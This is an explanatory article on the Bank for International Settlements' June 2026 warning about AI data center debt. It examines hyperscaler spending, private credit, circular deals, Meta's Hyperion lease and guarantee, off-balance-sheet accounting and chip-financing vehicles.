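# The BIS's June 2026 warning on AI data center debt: opaque financing, leverage and assets pledged more than once

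## Who builds AI data centers, and why do they now borrow to do it?

On 28 June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that AI companies are taking on more debt and that poorly disclosed private deals tie them together. The BIS is a Basel institution owned by central banks, and it hosts the committees that set banking standards. *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its Annual Economic Report, also raised the risk that borrowers pledge the same asset several times, though it documented no case of this. How serious the warning is depends on who builds the data centers and whose money they use.

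An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use these centers to train AI models and run them for customers. Several companies usually share the work, and their roles are easiest to understand by starting with the user's payment and following where the money goes.

Someone who subscribes to a chatbot pays an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains frontier models. The lab buys or rents most of its computing power, often from a hyperscaler, which is a very large cloud computing company. Most counts of hyperscalers include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The seller can also be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Hyperscalers and neoclouds in turn pay chip makers, especially Nvidia. Some money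 also flows back when chip makers and hyperscalers buy stakes in labs and neoclouds, which commit to buying chips or computing power for years. This arrangement is known as circular financing.

The building may belong to another company, a developer that finds a site, arranges the power, puts up the data center and leases it to a hyperscaler. The BIS observes that hyperscalers increasingly outsource construction to such developers, which makes them dependent on other companies' schedules. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because third parties were late in delivering capacity. Developers hire engineering and construction contractors, whose balance sheets the BIS describes as comparatively weak. These contractors would be among the first to lose work if a hyperscaler stopped building.

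Their lenders are banks, insurers, funds that make loans directly, and investors who buy companies' bonds. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an article in the BIS Quarterly Review of March 2026, reports that banks also give funding lines to the vehicles that borrow from funds and insurers. A bank can therefore have money in a data center without having lent to the company that uses it.

The roles overlap. Alphabet's finance chief has said that the company builds most of its data centers but leases some, and that it uses both its own chips and Nvidia's in them. Alphabet now also sells its own chips to other companies. SpaceX, which includes the AI lab xAI, spends so much that some lists of hyperscalers include it instead of Oracle, so two totals for "the five hyperscalers" may not cover the same companies.

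### What the money buys

Most of the cost of a data center is computing equipment. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS staff bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), uses a standard rule of thumb that one quarter of the spending goes on the physical structure and three quarters on the computing equipment. Alphabet reported a somewhat different split for the third quarter of 2026. It told analysts that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers, according to remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The difference may only mean that Alphabet is putting up buildings before it buys the chips to fill them, or that the chips it designs itself cost it less than Nvidia's.

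Neither split lists the site or the power supply separately. Alphabet's building category covers assets with useful lives of seven to 40 years, a range wide enough for both shorter-lived electrical equipment and a long-lasting concrete shell. Servers and networking equipment generally have a useful life of six years.

Those lifetimes matter to anyone who lends. Take $100 of spending in Alphabet's proportions. The $65 of equipment loses about $10.80 of book value every year. The $35 of building loses $5 a year if all of it lasts only seven years, and less than $1 if all of it lasts 40. The equipment therefore accounts for at least two thirds of the yearly loss of value, and perhaps more than nine tenths. A data center looks like real estate, but most of the money in it has to come back within about six years, or the owner must find new money for the next set of chips. (Six years is the company's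 own accounting estimate. The price of a used chip can fall faster or slower than that.)

### From cash flow to debt

Until recently, the large technology companies hardly needed to borrow to build data centers. Aldasoro and colleagues show that they carried less debt than other American companies and paid for investment out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from its customers after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. A company with negative free cash flow must draw on its savings, sell new shares or borrow.

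In June the BIS put the five largest hyperscalers' AI-related capital spending at more than $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together, and found that it was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow. The companies have since raised their plans. The four other than Oracle now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 alone, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The table uses company guidance that Fitzgerald collected, with Microsoft's third-quarter figure from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

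| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

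These totals include more than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the rest includes its retail and delivery business. With SpaceX added, plans for 2026 total as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The investment bank Jefferies put the consensus forecast for the same four companies at $1.04 trillion, roughly 40% above this year's plans, in a note of 5 November that 金融界 reported in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), reaches its higher figure by also counting Oracle and SpaceX. But Jefferies strategist Christopher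 Wood thinks the race may peak in 2026 or at least pause, and the note reports signs that investors are less willing to finance the projects.

Alphabet's third quarter shows how a very profitable company ends up borrowing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company generated $42.3 billion of operating cash and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving it $9.1 billion short. It raised $28.7 billion by selling notes, a form of bond, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and it bought back no stock. The quarter was unusually poor for cash because Alphabet was building up inventory and paying tax bills. But over the first nine months of the year, it also spent more on property and equipment (about $132 billion) than it generated in operating cash ($127.1 billion).

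Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez counts, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. The four companies in the table together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a September study, found that the AI build-out had not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. CFO Dive reported that the study identified the key risk as a move from cash to debt "before returns validate the spending". By 2 December, S&P Global was describing that move as under way in a new report, which 金融界 summarized in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026). The report relies on analysts' forecasts for the five hyperscalers, including Oracle. After the October results, those analysts raised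 their capex forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion, but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion. They now expect capex to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in all three years, and their forecast of net debt (debt minus cash) for 2028 has doubled since August. The companies could still cut the spending plans behind these forecasts.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that spreading the spending on data centers over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity does not come in that form. "We can fund this plan," he said. The BIS's explanation is that each company believes only a few will end up dominating the market and spends to be among them, so together they may commit more than the returns will justify. These explanations can both be true. Microsoft reports more demand than it can supply, which is some evidence for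 Jassy's view, but Microsoft is a seller, and its current demand is little guide to demand in 2030.

Companies could also sell more shares, as Alphabet did. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that this is often unsuitable because AI share prices swing widely and new shares dilute existing owners. Debt lets a company spread the cost over the years in which the data center earns money. FactSet (2026) finds the hyperscalers combining bonds, share sales and large leases.

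For a hyperscaler, borrowing is largely a choice. Microsoft took in almost $183 billion of operating cash in its last fiscal year and could scale back its plans if credit became expensive. A neocloud or developer has no comparable source of cash and must borrow to build at all. Lending to individual projects has grown very fast. *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (Reuters, 2025) cites a UBS estimate that AI data center and project financing reached $125 billion by November 2025, up from $15 billion in the same period of 2024.

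### How a secured loan works

To see what the credit terms mean, suppose a baker buys a $30,000 delivery van with $3,000 of savings and a $27,000 loan. The loan is secured, which means the lender may seize the van and sell it if the baker stops paying. The van is the collateral, and the lender's legal claim on it is a lien. If another lender also takes a claim on the van, it has a second lien and receives nothing from a sale until the first lender has received the full $27,000.

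The baker's cousin lends another $1,000 on a handshake. That debt is unsecured, which means the cousin can demand repayment but has no claim on the van or any other particular asset. Bonds of large, profitable companies are usually unsecured too, and their buyers rely on the earnings of the whole company.

The baker's own $3,000 is equity, which absorbs losses first. If the van sells for $27,000, the secured lender gets everything back and the baker loses the $3,000. If it sells for $24,000, the lender loses $3,000 as well. Leverage is assets divided by equity, here $30,000 over $3,000, or ten. At that leverage, a 10% fall in the van's value uses up the equity. Had the baker put in $15,000, leverage would be two, and the van could lose half its value before the lender lost anything.

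Lenders charge a higher interest rate for this risk. If the government can borrow at 4% and the baker pays 7%, the difference of three percentage points is called the credit spread. The spread widens when lenders start to doubt that the bakery will repay, and its next loan then costs more.

Private credit is a loan that comes from an investment fund or an insurer rather than a bank and does not trade on a public market. The borrower and lender negotiate the terms directly, and the lender normally keeps the loan until the borrower repays it. Outsiders see no market price and, in many cases, cannot see the contract. Aldasoro and colleagues think private credit suits large building projects because the terms can allow for delays in construction or power supply. In their data, private credit funds charge AI firms an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, and 46% of the loans are secured. Their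 category of AI firms also includes "big data" and cloud businesses, so these figures describe a much wider group than data center builders.

The van's proportions come from a real deal a million times larger. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. Blue Owl's side borrows through a project vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, puts the vehicle's funding at $27 billion in loans from private credit funds and $3 billion of equity from Blue Owl, so its leverage is ten. Leverage for the whole project should be somewhat lower, since Meta holds a 20% share. Meta is also the tenant, and its lease payments start in 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

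## What did the BIS say in June 2026, and on what evidence?

The BIS's June warning covers deals like Hyperion but names no project. Most of what the headlines reported comes from one six-sentence paragraph about the opacity of AI financing. The surrounding pages contain charts of borrowing, a model of the race between hyperscalers and a comparison with earlier investment booms.

The paragraph carries weight partly because it appeared in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). The BIS's general manager, Hernández de Cos (2026), called the Annual Economic Report the bank's "flagship publication" in *Strengthening foundations for the future*. The report's disclaimer covers only the member central banks, whose views may differ. BIS Bulletins, which are short staff papers, carry a disclaimer that their views may also differ from the BIS's. So does the March article on AI infrastructure,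 which Insurance Journal (2026) attributes to Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. The June text is therefore the BIS's own judgment, but it has no legal force. Banking standards come from the Basel Committee, and the report is not one of its documents.

AI investment is one of four "pressure points" in the chapter, along with inflation, financial vulnerabilities and weak public finances. The BIS treats AI debt mainly as something that would worsen the damage if AI revenues disappoint or inflation forces interest rates up. It gives no probability for either event.

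### The evidence on borrowing

Four charts in the chapter and one in the general manager's speech relate to AI debt and circular deals. The BIS plots the amounts but does not state them in the text, so the table gives the range of each chart's scale.

| What the BIS plotted | Companies covered | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross debt issuance per year | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | $0 to $160 billion | Company data; Bank of America's projection for 2026 |
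| Yearly net change in long-term debt | 7 hyperscalers and 43 infrastructure providers | –$100 billion to $300 billion | Financial statements |
| Share of all debt issued by non-financial companies (speech) | 9 hyperscalers and 32 infrastructure providers | 0% to 10% | Company and market data |
| Change since January 2025 in the cost of insuring against default | 14 AI firms rated BBB or better | –0.2 to 0.2 percentage points | Market prices |
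| Announced multi-year commitments, April 2026 | AI labs, hyperscalers, chip makers | $0 to $800 billion | Company announcements, filings, press estimates |

The BIS writes of AI firms' "rising leverage", but none of these charts measures leverage. They show how much companies borrow, and a company can borrow more without becoming more leveraged. Suppose it has $100 of assets, $20 of debt and $80 of equity, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 1.25. If it borrows another $20 and keeps $80 of new profit, its debt doubles, but its assets rise to $200 and its equity to $160, so its leverage is still 1.25.

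There is little doubt that borrowing has grown. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, and borrowing was paying for a rising share of their spending. The chart of long-term debt may even miss some of the increase, because it draws on the published financial statements of hyperscalers and 43 infrastructure providers, which are power, construction, networking and cooling companies and neoclouds. A project vehicle like Hyperion's does not clearly belong in either group.

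In the chapter, the BIS also says that AI and information technology companies make up about 15% of the portfolios of direct lending funds, the largest part of private credit, after lending to them rose fourfold in five years. The footnote cites Aldasoro and colleagues, who give a share of almost 8% for AI firms alone. Including the rest of the technology sector could explain the higher figure, but the BIS does not show the calculation.

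The BIS's evidence that lenders have become more worried is thin. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors see more risk. The BIS averages these prices for a group that includes Nvidia, TSMC and Tencent as well as the hyperscalers, and finds that they have begun to rise "somewhat". The chart's scale ends at 0.2 percentage points, and a single company could account for much of such a move. If one company's price rose by 1.4 percentage points and the other 13 did not change, the average would rise by 0.1 points. The March article did find larger increases for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings. The average excludes neoclouds and independent AI labs, although neoclouds are among the companies that most need to borrow.

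### Circular deals

The claim about circular financing has the most data behind it of any in the opacity paragraph. The BIS added up the multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April 2026 and split them into circular and arm's-length deals. It counts a deal as circular when a hyperscaler takes a stake in an AI lab in exchange for the lab's promise to buy from it. The figures come from company announcements, filings with the US securities regulator, and reporting and estimates from Bloomberg, CNBC and *The Wall Street Journal*. The BIS concludes that the arrangements in the opacity paragraph account for "a sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue, but it does not quantify that share.

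The apparent size of the circular part depends on how the BIS counted deals. Suppose a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to buy $50 billion of computing power from it over several years. At most $10 billion of that can come from the hyperscaler's investment, so the lab has to find the other $40 billion from customers or other investors. The BIS does not explain in the chart's notes whether it counts such a deal as $10 billion or $50 billion.

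The evidence has smaller problems too. The chapter's text includes chip makers' stakes and neoclouds in circular deals, while the definition under the chart mentions only hyperscalers and labs. The text also applies the "sizeable share" to leased data centers, but the chart has no category for leases. A lab's planned spending is also a seller's future revenue, so adding the columns together would count some deals twice.

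Still, these are the best figures the BIS could assemble. It had to take some of them from newspapers, which is some evidence that the financing is opaque.

### Exit clauses and poor disclosure

The BIS writes that developers increasingly build data centers and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with "embedded exit clauses", but it gives no example and cites no source. The reference list in the chapter's web version includes a paper by a Columbia economist, but the text never cites the paper, and the reference list in the PDF of 28 June omits it.

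*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes one such lease, Meta's on Hyperion. It consists of five four-year terms, from 2029 to 2049, and Meta can give up part or all of the site at each renewal. If it does, the owners offer the property for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum.

The June text leaves out such guarantees, although the March article mentioned them. If Meta used its exit clause at Hyperion, the lenders would have a claim on Meta as well as an empty building. Someone who read only the June text might think they would have just the building. Hyperion alone doesn't show how common such protection is, and other leases may offer less of it.

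The BIS also finds the terms of these deals "typically poorly disclosed". "Typically" implies a pattern across many contracts, but the chapter does not report how many the BIS examined. Other research supports the finding. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that no single source of data connects the users of computing power with the buildings and the debts behind them. He adds that Hyperion's network of project vehicles makes it harder to trace who bears the risk. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes the financing of chips, power connections and data centers as much harder to observe than private credit loans to software companies, which outsiders can follow fairly well because many of the lending vehicles publish their portfolios.

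Even when public disclosure is poor, a fund that negotiates a loan knows its own contract. But it may not know what the borrower, or a company related to the borrower, has promised to someone else.

### The clause about pledging

The BIS chapter mentions repeated pledging only in the second half of its sentence on disclosure: "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". It describes no case, does not estimate how often this happens and cites no source for the risk.

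The material the BIS published on the same day does not fill the gap. Hernández de Cos spoke of "opaque and circular financing structures" but did not mention pledging. The BIS's press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), describes AI financing as "increasingly leveraged" and involving complex links within the supply chain, but does not mention pledging either. The January Bulletin, the March article and Van Nieuwerburgh's paper also do not mention it. The BIS may have heard of cases it cannot publish, but nothing in these documents indicates that it has.

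The clause is also ambiguous. "Such deals" could mean the leases in the previous sentence, the circular deals in the sentence before that, or both. The "asset" could be a building, a batch of chips or the rent that a tenant has promised to pay. Chicago Booth reports loans secured by the processors that run AI, but a loan against chips is an ordinary single pledge. A second pledge can be legal, like the second lien on the baker's van, or it can be a fraud that the borrower hides from both lenders, though the BIS doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

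I read the clause as an inference from poor disclosure. Lenders who cannot see one another's contracts will find it harder to check whether somebody else already has a claim on the same asset. That is reasonable, and a risk can be real before anyone has documented a case. But the inference does not establish how likely multiple pledging is or how much debt it might affect.

### The investment race and earlier booms

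The BIS has a more developed argument for why hyperscalers might spend too much. It uses an unpublished model by Rungcharoenkitkul, *AI investment race* (2026), of the kind economists call a contest.

In the simplest textbook contest, companies compete for a prize of $100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If every company does the best it can given what the others spend, two companies will spend $25 each, or $50 in total, and five will spend $16 each, or $80 in total. If the prize then turns out to be worth only $50, the two companies break even as a group, while the five lose $30 between them.

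The BIS's version adds debt and circular deals. In its bad case, AI productivity is 50% lower, which is an assumption rather than a forecast, and part of the financing unwinds. The sector as a whole can then end up with less revenue than it spent on investment and debt payments. The model shows how sensible decisions by each company could add up to a loss for all of them, but lenders cannot use it to estimate how likely that loss is.

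The BIS also points to the canal boom of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. It says each began with a real technical breakthrough that attracted more money than the commercial returns could justify, and that investment then fell and a recession followed.

The chart behind this comparison makes the AI boom look steeper than a like-for-like measure would. It plots investment as a multiple of its level just before each boom, using all US private fixed investment for the 1920s but only the hyperscalers' capital spending since 2023 for AI. A few companies can triple their spending far more easily than a whole country can.

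Comparisons of AI investment with past booms, as a share of GDP, give mixed results. Aldasoro and colleagues put the rise in AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, half the rise during the dot-com boom. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average 2.8% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, which would exceed the 2.4% he gives for American railroads after the Civil War. His projection assumes that developers will build as much as 200 gigawatts of new data center capacity, four times what the country has now.

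The BIS is not skeptical about the technology itself. It reports that AI often cuts the time for individual tasks by 20% to 50%, and that estimates of the economy-wide productivity gain are below one percentage point a year. Hernández de Cos thinks larger gains are "likely to arrive eventually". Lenders could lose money even if those gains arrive. If competition pushes down the price of AI, customers will get most of the benefit, and the companies that borrowed to build data centers may not earn enough to repay their debt.

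### What the headlines added

The comparison with 2008 comes from a passage about shares and corporate debt. When a company's value falls, its assets exceed its debts by less and it is more likely to default, so lenders want a higher credit spread. The BIS compared monthly share returns with changes in American corporate bond spreads from January 1997 to May 2026 and found that spreads tend to rise when shares fall. Large corrections in both markets at once are rare. The BIS names two, the financial crisis of 2008 and the rush for cash in March 2020, and writes that a new repricing "has the potential to be similarly disruptive" if it leads to a freeze in corporate credit. Either an AI bust or higher interest rates could set off such a repricing.

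The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) ends its headline with "as hard as the 2008 financial crisis". The BIS did name 2008 as a precedent, and the headline keeps the word "could", but the article omits the other precedent, March 2020. The 2008 crisis brought down banks and led to a long recession, whereas in 2020 central banks got credit moving again within weeks. The BIS did not predict a repeat of either. The speech and the press release do not compare an AI bust with 2008. When Hernández de Cos mentions the risk of another event like that crisis, he is talking about government debt.

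The Next Web and Quartz (2026) also describe pledging the same assets more than once as a danger specific to circular deals. The BIS's own sentence doesn't make clear whether it is.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, uses a headline about a boom "headed for a reckoning", though he notes that the BIS stops short of calling it a bubble. He also cites remarks to the *South China Morning Post* by Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, who thought a correction could play out far more quickly than past banking crises. That claim is stronger than anything in the chapter, which does not compare their speed. Gulf Times stayed closer to the press release and listed AI as one of several pressures on the world economy.

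### From "moderate" risk to pressure point

The BIS's tone had changed since January, when Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate". They reasoned in part that AI investment was not especially large by historical standards, and that AI loans were still only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending.

Even then, they warned that some financing structures might hide leverage by moving it off the balance sheet, and they mentioned circular financing and investors' doubts about the long-term value of data centers as collateral. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* reported that hidden leverage might undercut the "moderate" verdict.

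The March article described leases and guarantees that keep debt off hyperscalers' balance sheets as "shadow borrowing", and warned that trouble could spread through banks' funding lines or the guarantees. By June, the BIS no longer described the risk as "moderate" and wrote that a reversal of AI optimism could have "major financial consequences".

Some of the difference may come from who was writing. Staff economists gave their own views in January and March, and the institution gave its view in June, so this is not one author changing his mind. (The gap should not be exaggerated, since the January authors thank Hernández de Cos for his comments.)

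By June, hyperscalers had also raised their spending plans, and small investors had begun asking for their money back from some direct lending funds. The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up energy prices, and markets had started to expect higher interest rates. Higher rates would make AI debt more expensive to refinance even if AI revenues grew as planned, so the rise in energy prices was one reason for the June warning.

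## How does data center debt stay off the tenant's balance sheet?

In the deals that BIS economists called "shadow borrowing" in March, a separate company borrows the money and the hyperscaler becomes its tenant. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how such a deal usually works.

The sponsors first form a project vehicle to buy or develop the site. Outside investors supply most of its equity, and the hyperscaler keeps a minority stake. The equity usually covers only a small share of the cost, so the vehicle also sells debt privately to credit funds, insurers and other large investors.

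A new company with no customers could not borrow much on its own. The hyperscaler therefore signs a long-term lease, or a contract that reserves computing power or electricity, and it may add guarantees. Once the data center opens, the new company uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt, and its owners keep whatever remains.

If the hyperscaler had borrowed $10 billion and built the data center itself, it would report the building as an asset, the $10 billion as debt and the construction spending as capex. When a vehicle borrows and builds instead, the hyperscaler mostly reports rent, spread over many years. The capex totals that hyperscalers publish therefore leave out most of what these vehicles build.

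*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS Bulletin of 27 October, finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements fund a rising share of AI investment. Meta had announced two such deals by then, and the first is better documented.

### The Hyperion deal

Under the terms Meta (2025) announced, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the Hyperion joint venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners agreed to split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. That sum covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips, which Meta presumably buys itself.

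Meta had already begun construction when it gave the venture the land and unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The deal therefore returned some of the money Meta had spent, as well as paying for future work.

Accounts differ on who borrowed. Meta wrote that Blue Owl would raise part of its capital by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised the bank selling the debt, also says Blue Owl's funds issued it and invested the proceeds in the venture. Fortune (2025) and Van Nieuwerburgh treat the joint venture, which they call Beignet, as the borrower. Meta and Milbank's version is probably right because both worked on the deal.

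The difference matters to lenders because a loan to a company that owns 80% of a venture does not automatically come with a lien on the venture's buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the debt as backed by claims on future rent. Meta did not describe the collateral when it announced the deal.

Most of the lease terms come from the accounts Meta (2026) filed for the first quarter of 2026. Meta's note on the venture does not include the size or price of the debt, so those figures come from outside the company.

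| Term | Hyperion | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta, announcement and filing |
| Development cost | About $27 billion | Meta, announcement and filing |
| Debt | $27 billion, due in 2049, yielding 6.58% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Credit rating | A+ from S&P, one step below Meta's own | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Known buyers of the debt | PIMCO; BlackRock, for more than $3 billion | Meta, announcement; Fortune |
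| Lease | Four years from 2029, renewable up to 20 years in total | Meta, filing |
| Rent for the first term | $12.31 billion | Meta, filing |
| Exit right | Meta may decline to renew the lease on any of the properties | Meta, filing |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to about $28 billion, falling over time | Meta, filing |
| Period of the guarantee | First 16 years of operation | Meta, announcement |

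Meta's filing shows a commitment to the first four years only, with options on the rest, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta has committed to five leases in a row.

The $27 billion of debt and the $27 billion of development costs are separate figures that happen to match. Blue Owl's 80% share of the costs is $21.6 billion, which is $5.4 billion less than the debt. Much of that difference probably pays interest until the leases start in 2029, since 6.58% on $27 billion is almost $1.8 billion a year.

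### What happens if Meta leaves

Four years is a short commitment for a data center of this kind. Bisnow reports that leases to hyperscalers typically run for at least ten years, and Hyperion's lenders are not due to be fully repaid until 2049.

The first term's rent is about $3.1 billion a year. If the borrower repaid $27 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years, the rent would cover each installment of about $2.5 billion. But when Meta could leave after four years, the borrower would still owe about $24 billion.

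Meta covers this gap with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up a shortfall if the property is worth less than an agreed minimum. The minimums initially total about $28 billion. If Meta left while that figure applied, it would owe $8 billion if the campus was worth $20 billion, and nothing if it was worth $30 billion.

Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), written before the partners had settled the final amount, reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

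In July, Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, again owned 80/20 and without the chips. The development costs are about $14 billion, the debt is $12.5 billion, and the four-year leases have four options to extend. Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion. In both this deal and the previous one, the guarantee is roughly 4% larger than the debt. Meta has not explained how it chose the figures, but they are consistent with a guarantee meant to protect the lenders.

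If Meta stays at Hyperion past the 16th year, it takes on a final four-year term that ends in 2049, when the debt falls due. So at each renewal date, the lenders should get either four more years of Meta's rent or a claim under the guarantee.

This protection may be incomplete in two ways. Meta owes the payment only if "certain other conditions" hold, and it does not list them. The filing also measures the shortfall from the property's fair value, which is an estimate, while Van Nieuwerburgh describes a shortfall measured from the actual sale price. Suppose an appraiser values the campus at $20 billion but the best offer is $17 billion. Under the filing's wording, the owners and their lenders would still be $3 billion short of the threshold after Meta's payment.

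### Why Meta does not report the vehicle's debt

A company normally has to consolidate any business it controls, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own. For an ordinary subsidiary, control usually means owning most of the voting shares. That test works badly for a vehicle with very little equity, because its shareholders may bear little of the risk.

American accounting rules therefore have a separate category for such vehicles, the variable interest entity. A company must consolidate one if it both has power over the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant.

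Meta could certainly bear large losses. It puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.99 billion, well above the $27 billion the campus should cost to develop. That total includes $28 billion for the guarantee, $12.31 billion of rent and $2.37 billion for Meta's existing stake. The remaining $3.3 billion or so is money Meta still expects to put in. (The maximum assumes, in effect, that Meta pays the whole first term's rent and then leaves a worthless campus.)

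Meta's case for leaving the venture out of its accounts therefore depends on who has power over the venture's most important decisions. Meta concluded that these decisions concern remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, and that it does not control them. Meta manages the construction and the properties, but it judged those activities less important to the venture's results.

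This judgment is debatable. The campus needs remarketing only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to renew, so a critic could reasonably call renewal the most important decision. In Meta's defense, most tenants can choose whether to renew without controlling their landlord, and the owners would have a lot at stake in finding a new tenant for a two-gigawatt campus. Meta writes that the conclusion required "significant judgment". It already treated the venture as an outside investment in its December 2025 balance sheet, which comes from audited accounts.

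### Why the lease looks smaller than the commitment

A company that does not consolidate its landlord must still record the rent it owes as a liability. The liability is the present value of the payments, since a dollar of rent due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. The tenant counts rent for the term it has signed for, plus any renewals it is "reasonably certain" to take up.

The lease liability a tenant records depends heavily on whether it counts renewal options. A tenant that pays $100 at the end of each year and discounts future payments at 6% records a liability of $1,147 for a 20-year lease. If the lease instead runs for four years with options to renew for another 16, and the tenant is not reasonably certain to renew, it records $347. The building and the yearly rent are the same, and the tenant may well stay for 20 years in both cases.

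The smaller liability also shrinks as the tenant pays rent. Just before the first renewal, the tenant might report almost no lease liability even though its landlord still owed most of the original loan. If the tenant renewed, it would add another four years of rent to its liability.

Meta would have to record a liability for the guarantee if a payment were probable, but it has judged that one is not. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the result a form of regulatory arbitrage, because Meta records neither the future leases nor the guarantee, although one or the other is "certain to materialize".

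That is slightly too strong, since Meta could leave a campus that had kept its value and owe nothing under the guarantee. But he is right that a large commitment can meet neither test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, a 20% chance that it leaves and owes a payment, and a 20% chance that it leaves and owes nothing. A 60% chance is too low to make renewal reasonably certain, and a 20% chance is too low to make a guarantee payment probable. Meta would record neither the renewal rent nor the guarantee payment, although it had an 80% chance of paying one or the other.

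For Hyperion, even the first four years of rent are not yet on the tenant's balance sheet. A tenant records a lease when it begins, generally when the owner makes the property available. Until then, the tenant reports the commitment in a footnote.

The amounts in these footnotes have grown very quickly. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, reports $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of March. BTW Media gives $278.99 billion for the end of June. By the October filing, the figure was $355.7 billion, compared with about $80.9 billion of long-term debt on the balance sheet, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) puts the total for five hyperscalers at about $1.3 trillion.

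Adding the $355.7 billion to Meta's debt would be misleading because, as BTW Media points out, leases that have not begun are neither current debt nor money already spent. Some of Meta's leases run for as long as 30 years. A lease total can understate what a company ends up paying, because it may leave out optional renewals and payments under guarantees.

Not all of Meta's leases are short. In July it signed about $68 billion of data center leases that run for 18 to 20 years and start in 2027 and 2028. These will stay in a footnote for a year or two, until they start, and then most of their present value should appear on the balance sheet.

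Meta discloses the $45.99 billion for Hyperion in its accounts, but readers have to know which notes to look in. Meta's note on the venture does not show how much Blue Owl's side has borrowed or at what interest rate.

### Deals that finance the chips

Hyperion's lenders are financing property that should last for decades. Several large deals in 2026 finance chips instead, and those lenders need to be repaid before 2049.

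According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion for a vehicle that buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle sold its debt in three parts. Banks bought $6 billion at one percentage point above the US government's borrowing rate. Apollo's insurer Athene and other institutions bought $24 billion at 5.75%. The last $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. An Apollo affiliate owns the vehicle and put in $800 million of equity, about 2% of the total.

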